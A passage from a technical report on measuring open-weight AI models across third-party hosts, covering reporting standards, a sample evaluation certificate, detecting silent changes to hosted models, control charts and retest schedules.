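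Nobody can measure R precisely, but the timing of the decision affects it. A developer can delay the release or train the model further before it publishes the weights, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. False reassurance therefore does the most harm before release. Outside evaluators may also have to rely on the developer's hosting at that stage, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3.

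Once a model has been released, wrongly clearing it leaves defenders unprepared, while a false alarm may lead to needless restrictions or divert effort from a more dangerous model. A mistake about one host's filter is easier to correct, because the host can change the filter the next day. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept a smaller guard band for filter results.

### Reporting the highest result across hosts

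When several hosts run the same dangerous-capability test, averaging their scores is usually wrong. The highest score is closer to what the evaluator wants to know, because an attacker can choose the best host or run the weights privately, and a broken parser that lowers the score on another host offers no protection.

The highest score is also biased upward, because the evaluator is partly selecting for luck. If six identical hosts each run a test once and the standard deviation between runs is 2.0 points, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. A model with a true score of 28% would then have an expected highest score of 30.5%, just over the 30% limit. Averaging four runs on each host reduces the bias to about 1.3 points. The bias grows slowly with the number of hosts.

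The evaluator should use the first results only to choose a host, then rerun the test on that host and report the new score. The evaluator should also check why that host did best. It may have a better tool parser, which is a legitimate way to bring out the model's ability, or it may be running a different model. The report should give the reference value, the confirmed best result, and the number of hosts tried.

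For safeguards, the corresponding figure is the weakest protection on any host. Timm and colleagues point out that someone blocked by one model's safeguards could try another model. The same applies to different hosts of one model. The same selection bias makes the weakest host look worse than it is, so that host also needs a second test. The result from the unfiltered reference matters even more for an open-weight model, because hosts' filters can't protect against misuse of a copy that someone runs privately.

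### Sending sensitive tests to outside hosts

Every request to an outside host gives that host a copy of the test question and the model's answer, which it could keep or leak. If a router retries a failed request with another company, that company gets a copy too. NIST's notice about hosting models for CAISI ruled out keeping data, but few evaluators can negotiate such terms with every host.

MLCommons limits what it exposes. Maple and colleagues chose open-weight models partly to control data retention, and built their prompts from a public practice set instead of MLCommons' private test set. They withheld the exact attacks and reserved the full records for authorised reviewers. Kaya published the verdict for each numbered prompt but not the models' answers to harmful prompts.

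An evaluator can run the most sensitive questions only on the reference implementation, on machines they control, and send outside hosts harmless tasks that need similar skills. For a cyber evaluation, these could be long programming tasks with the same tools and reply lengths. If a host performs as well as the reference on these tasks, it probably runs the model well enough for the reference's capability score to apply. This method doesn't work for testing safeguards, since harmless tasks won't trigger a filter. To test a filter, the evaluator has to send requests that look harmful, but can choose ones whose answers are already public or wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack.

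## Reporting results and keeping them valid

Nobody can reconcile GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores, because neither assessment reports the inference engine, the number of attempts or the results for each task. Academic papers often leave out similar details. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers published from 2023 to 2025 at five leading machine learning and language conferences. They used a language model to find the 9,018 papers whose researchers ran open-weight models themselves, then checked each for code and the name of an inference engine.

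| What the paper provides | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A link to code or a project page | 6,761 of 9,018 papers | 75% |
| A file listing the required software | 3,860 of 6,098 GitHub repositories | 63% |
| No code, but the engine's name in the text | 820 of 2,257 papers | 36% |

The 6,098 repositories include 460 that were deleted, empty or without any code. Of all 9,018 papers, 43% had a software list that Pape and colleagues could find, though they didn't inspect the 663 links to other sites. Even a list may not be enough, because if it includes vLLM without a version number, anyone who follows it a year later will probably install a different release.

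These researchers controlled their own machines, so they could have recorded everything. Evaluators who use someone else's service have less information to begin with.

### Reporting by degree of control

Pape and colleagues recommend reporting different details for self-hosted models, managed hosts and routers. The table adds several items to their lists: everything about filters, everything about failures except a router's retries and fallbacks, the date of a self-hosted test, and the time of each request sent through a router.

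| | Self-hosted | Managed host | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact files and precision | Exact identifier and any revision the host reveals | Model that answered each request |
| Software | Engine, version, template and optimisation settings | Any system fingerprint | Router's API version and routing policy |
| Where it ran | Hardware | Host's name | Host that answered each request |
| Settings | All decoding settings | All API parameters | Exact parameters of each request |
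| Time | Date of the test | Dates of the test and its repeats | Time of each request |
| Failures | Crashes and cut-off replies | Errors, empty replies and retries | The same, and whether fallbacks were on |
| Filters | Any the evaluator added | Any the host discloses, and blocks observed | The same for each host, and for the router |

A system fingerprint is a code in the reply's metadata that should change whenever the host changes its setup. Pape and colleagues want every host to provide one. It would reveal updates by an honest host, but not changes that a host wanted to hide.

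A report on a self-hosted model should include enough detail for someone else to rebuild the system. If the model runs on a managed host, readers can only repeat the same requests and check whether the answers have changed. If requests go through a router, the evaluator should at least keep enough metadata to sort the answers by host afterwards.

Naming a self-hosted engine may not help for long. Of the 121 self-hosted engines that Pape and colleagues found in January 2026, 43 had received no updates for six months. The evaluator should therefore archive the container as well as name the engine.

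### What official guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under this document, evaluators should record the model version, the host, "any known serving details", the exact version of the test code and every setting. They should also report uncertainty, say whether safeguards were on, and keep complete logs of the model's answers and the grader's verdicts.

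The Network suggests running its check against the developer's published scores on a small exploratory set, which may contain only two to five questions. Suppose a healthy model gets 80% of questions right and a faulty version gets 60%. With five questions, the faulty version would get at least four right about a third of the time. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 35, it would pass about 10% of the time, while the healthy model would fail about 3% of the time.

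The guidance also doesn't list which serving details to record, and it doesn't call for a comparison with other hosts or a date when the result expires. It excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes safeguard tests and covers agent tests only in part, although filters and tool parsers matter most in these two kinds of test.

The Network's document builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, which could fill part of the gap. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version, and one might come out under another number. The centre's latest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), belongs to a new series, SP 2400.

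Another NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers public documentation of models and datasets. Its basic model template requires only enough information to identify the model, and information about evaluation and maintenance is optional. The draft also defines a model as its architecture and parameters, so it leaves out filters and other parts of the served configuration.

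Evaluators could work around this by writing a "profile". Amironesei and Dunietz let anyone write one, and it can add fields to a template and make optional fields compulsory. A profile for hosted models could require the host, dates, manifest hash and test results.

### A sample certificate

The certificate below shows what such a profile might require. All the details are invented, and the scores match host D's in the earlier examples. The manifest hash covers the whole manifest file, so this one code identifies every file and setting of the reference implementation.

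| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Average share of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions that host D's gpt-oss-120b service answers correctly in one attempt at high reasoning effort, on the dates below; failed and blocked requests count as wrong |
| Reference | gpt-oss-120b reference, version 1.0, manifest SHA-256 d81c…; reference value 80.0% ± 1.0 points |
| Host and dates | Host D, through its own API, 9–13 November 2026 |
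| Conformance: tool calls | Passed; trigger similarity 0.85, limit 0.82 |
| Conformance: score | 2.0 points below the reference; 90% interval −3.8 to −0.2; equivalence within 3 points not shown |
| Score | 78.0% ± 2.1 points (k = 2); 618 of 792 answers correct over four runs |
| Uncertainty budget | Runs 1.0 points; answer extraction 0.3; combined 1.04 |
| Outside the budget | Choice of questions and differences between hosts, because the measurand fixes both |
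| Refusals, blocks and failures | Model refused 2 requests; host blocked 6; 8 replies were empty or cut off |
| Exclusions | Long inputs, images, safeguards, other request formats and access through a router |
| Expiry | 13 December 2026, or 11 February 2027 if daily monitoring finds no change |
| Evidence | Result of every question in every run, with raw replies on request |

Different readers need different figures from the certificate. A customer of host D needs the 78.0% score. Someone interested in the weights can leave out the 14 requests that the host blocked or failed to answer, which raises the score to 79.4%. Most of the two-point gap to the reference therefore seems to come from the service around the model. Someone who wants to know how the service would do on similar questions must also count the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which widens the range to about ±4.5 points.

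A certificate for a dangerous-capability test should also state any limit the result will be compared with and the guard band.

Most readers will see only a sentence or two from the certificate, so the wording matters. A weak report might say:

> gpt-oss-120b scores 78% on GPQA-Diamond.

A better version is:

> Host D's gpt-oss-120b service scored 78.0% ± 2.1 points on GPQA-Diamond at high reasoning effort on 9–13 November 2026, compared with 80.0% ± 1.0 points for the reference implementation.

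For the safeguard test on host X in the earlier example, the evaluator should write that the host blocked 90 of 200 harmful requests, and that the model refused 41 of the remaining 110 and gave harmful answers to 69. A report that the model "refused 66% of harmful requests" would be weaker because it counts the host's blocks as the model's refusals.

### Detecting changes between tests

A certificate for a hosted service becomes misleading if the host changes its set-up, but checking for changes by rerunning benchmarks is expensive. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

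Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, propose a much cheaper check. The evaluator sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the evaluator averages them over many requests and compares two periods:

S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

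Suppose one token's average goes from −1.20 to −1.25 and another's from −1.90 to −1.75. Then S is (0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.10. A shuffling test like the one for MMD shows whether S is larger than would be expected by chance.

The main limitation is access. Only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's text output. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At a temperature of zero, rounding makes the model switch between the two, which is also why near-ties make scores noisy. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, and then only one token appears.

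To find border inputs, the evaluator sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that don't get the same answer every time. The evaluator then samples five of them 50 times each as a baseline and three times each at every later check. If an input's top two tokens are equally likely, its three samples will all match a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. All five inputs will do this in the same check only about one time in a thousand. Hourly checks would still produce eight or nine such false alarms a year, so the evaluator should wait to see whether a change lasts.

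The table compares the methods on small models that the researchers deliberately altered. The AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs assume hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
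| Border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| MMD | 0.67 | $146 |

The border-input result comes from the later study, which used more models and some smaller changes, so the first two rows are not directly comparable. Neither study included quantized models among the altered versions. Quantization changes nearly every weight and should be easier to detect than a single step of fine-tuning, but someone should test this.

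Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes on 189 live endpoints over more than four months, 34 of them to open-weight models. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Border inputs revealed lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

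The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. The method did not work for gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock because Bedrock hides the model's reasoning, which includes its first token.

Both methods can show that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. *You've Changed* (2025) acknowledges that its detector, which uses longer text, can't identify the cause of a change in an application's behaviour either. Checks on the first token would also miss a new reply limit or a broken tool parser, so the evaluator needs a small set of real tasks to detect those.

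### Control charts

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at NIST say that methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment are still immature. But factories have used control charts for about a century to detect when a machine drifts, and the same method works for a probe set, which is a fixed set of test requests.

Suppose an evaluator chooses 40 requests, including science questions, tool calls, long inputs and a few requests where the model should not use a tool. In 20 baseline runs, the host averages 32 correct responses, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The simplest chart raises an alarm when a result is more than three standard deviations from the average, here below 27.5 or above 36.5. If the results are roughly normally distributed, daily checks will give about one false alarm a year.

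This chart detects a sudden failure quickly but is slow to detect a small one. If a fault lowers the average by 1.5 requests, the alarm will take about 44 days. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Chauvin and colleagues mention as a possible improvement to log-probability tracking, is faster because it adds up small shortfalls:

new total = old total + (average − result) / standard deviation − 0.5

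The total starts at zero, and the evaluator resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. A total above 5 raises an alarm.

| Day | Requests right | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 29 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 30 | 4.17 |
| 6 | 29 | 5.67 |

None of these results would trigger the simpler chart, but the CUSUM chart raises an alarm on day 6. The CUSUM chart takes about ten days on average to detect a fault of 1.5 requests. A second running total can detect unexpected improvements.

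When an alarm occurs, the evaluator should also run the probe set on the reference implementation. If the reference implementation's score has fallen too, the fault is probably in the evaluator's own software. The evaluator should keep the probe set private, as with conformance tests.

### Expiry dates and triggers for retesting

The live studies give a rough basis for choosing an expiry date. Log-probability tracking found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, and border inputs found about 2.4. If changes occur at random, the chance of at least one in t days is

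1 − e^(−changes per year × t/365)

| Time since the test | At 0.86 changes a year | At 2.4 changes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7% | 18% |
| 90 days | 19% | 45% |
| One year | 58% | 91% |

Both rates are uncertain. The border-input study covered only eight changes on mostly cheap endpoints, and log-probability tracking used a strict threshold that would miss small changes. Fireworks averaged 2.2 detected changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none. Many changes may not affect a benchmark score. Still, 30 days is a reasonable default for a hosted service without monitoring, and 90 days for one with daily checks.

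Some events should prompt a retest before then.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The host announces an update, or its fingerprint changes | Conformance tests, then the full test if they fail |
| A detector or control chart raises an alarm | Probe set on the host and the reference, then conformance tests |
| The developer corrects the weights or template | Manifest, test vectors and reference value |
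| The answer key or grader changes | Scoring of the saved replies |
| Someone finds a better prompt or agent | Dangerous-capability test on the reference |

A host's update doesn't affect the reference value, because the archived weights and software stay the same. But a dangerous-capability score for the reference can still become outdated if better tools let people get better performance from the same weights.

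### A minimum version for small evaluators

A university group with a few hundred dollars can't run a large reference implementation or test every host. The Network says it is still an open question which practices such evaluators should prioritise. A sensible rule is to first record the information that nobody can recover later. Another researcher can calculate the uncertainty from saved results years afterwards, but can't find out which host answered a request if nobody recorded it.

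| | Minimum version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Host | One named host, with fallbacks off | Reference implementation and several hosts |
| Records | Dates, settings, raw replies and results for each question | The same, with a complete manifest and archived container |
| Checks | 50 questions compared with the developer's score, and a few tool calls if the test uses tools | Functional and statistical conformance tests |
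| Uncertainty | Variation between at least three runs, with a list of sources not measured | Full uncertainty budget |
| Safeguards | Separate counts of refusals, suspected blocks and failures | The same requests on an unfiltered reference |
| Monitoring | None, with expiry after 30 days | Daily change detection and a probe set, with expiry after 90 days |
| Outside check | Published results for each question | A second evaluator repeats the test |

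The minimum version adds little to the cost of the evaluation, since it mostly involves saving information that the test software already receives. Its results apply only to the named host on the stated dates. It isn't enough to reassure a government that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

A change detector is a good choice for a small evaluator that can afford only one improvement, because it costs little. Checking a real endpoint hourly with border inputs would cost an average of $0.52 a year. An independent body could also monitor popular hosts and publish the alarms, so that small evaluators wouldn't each have to run their own checks.
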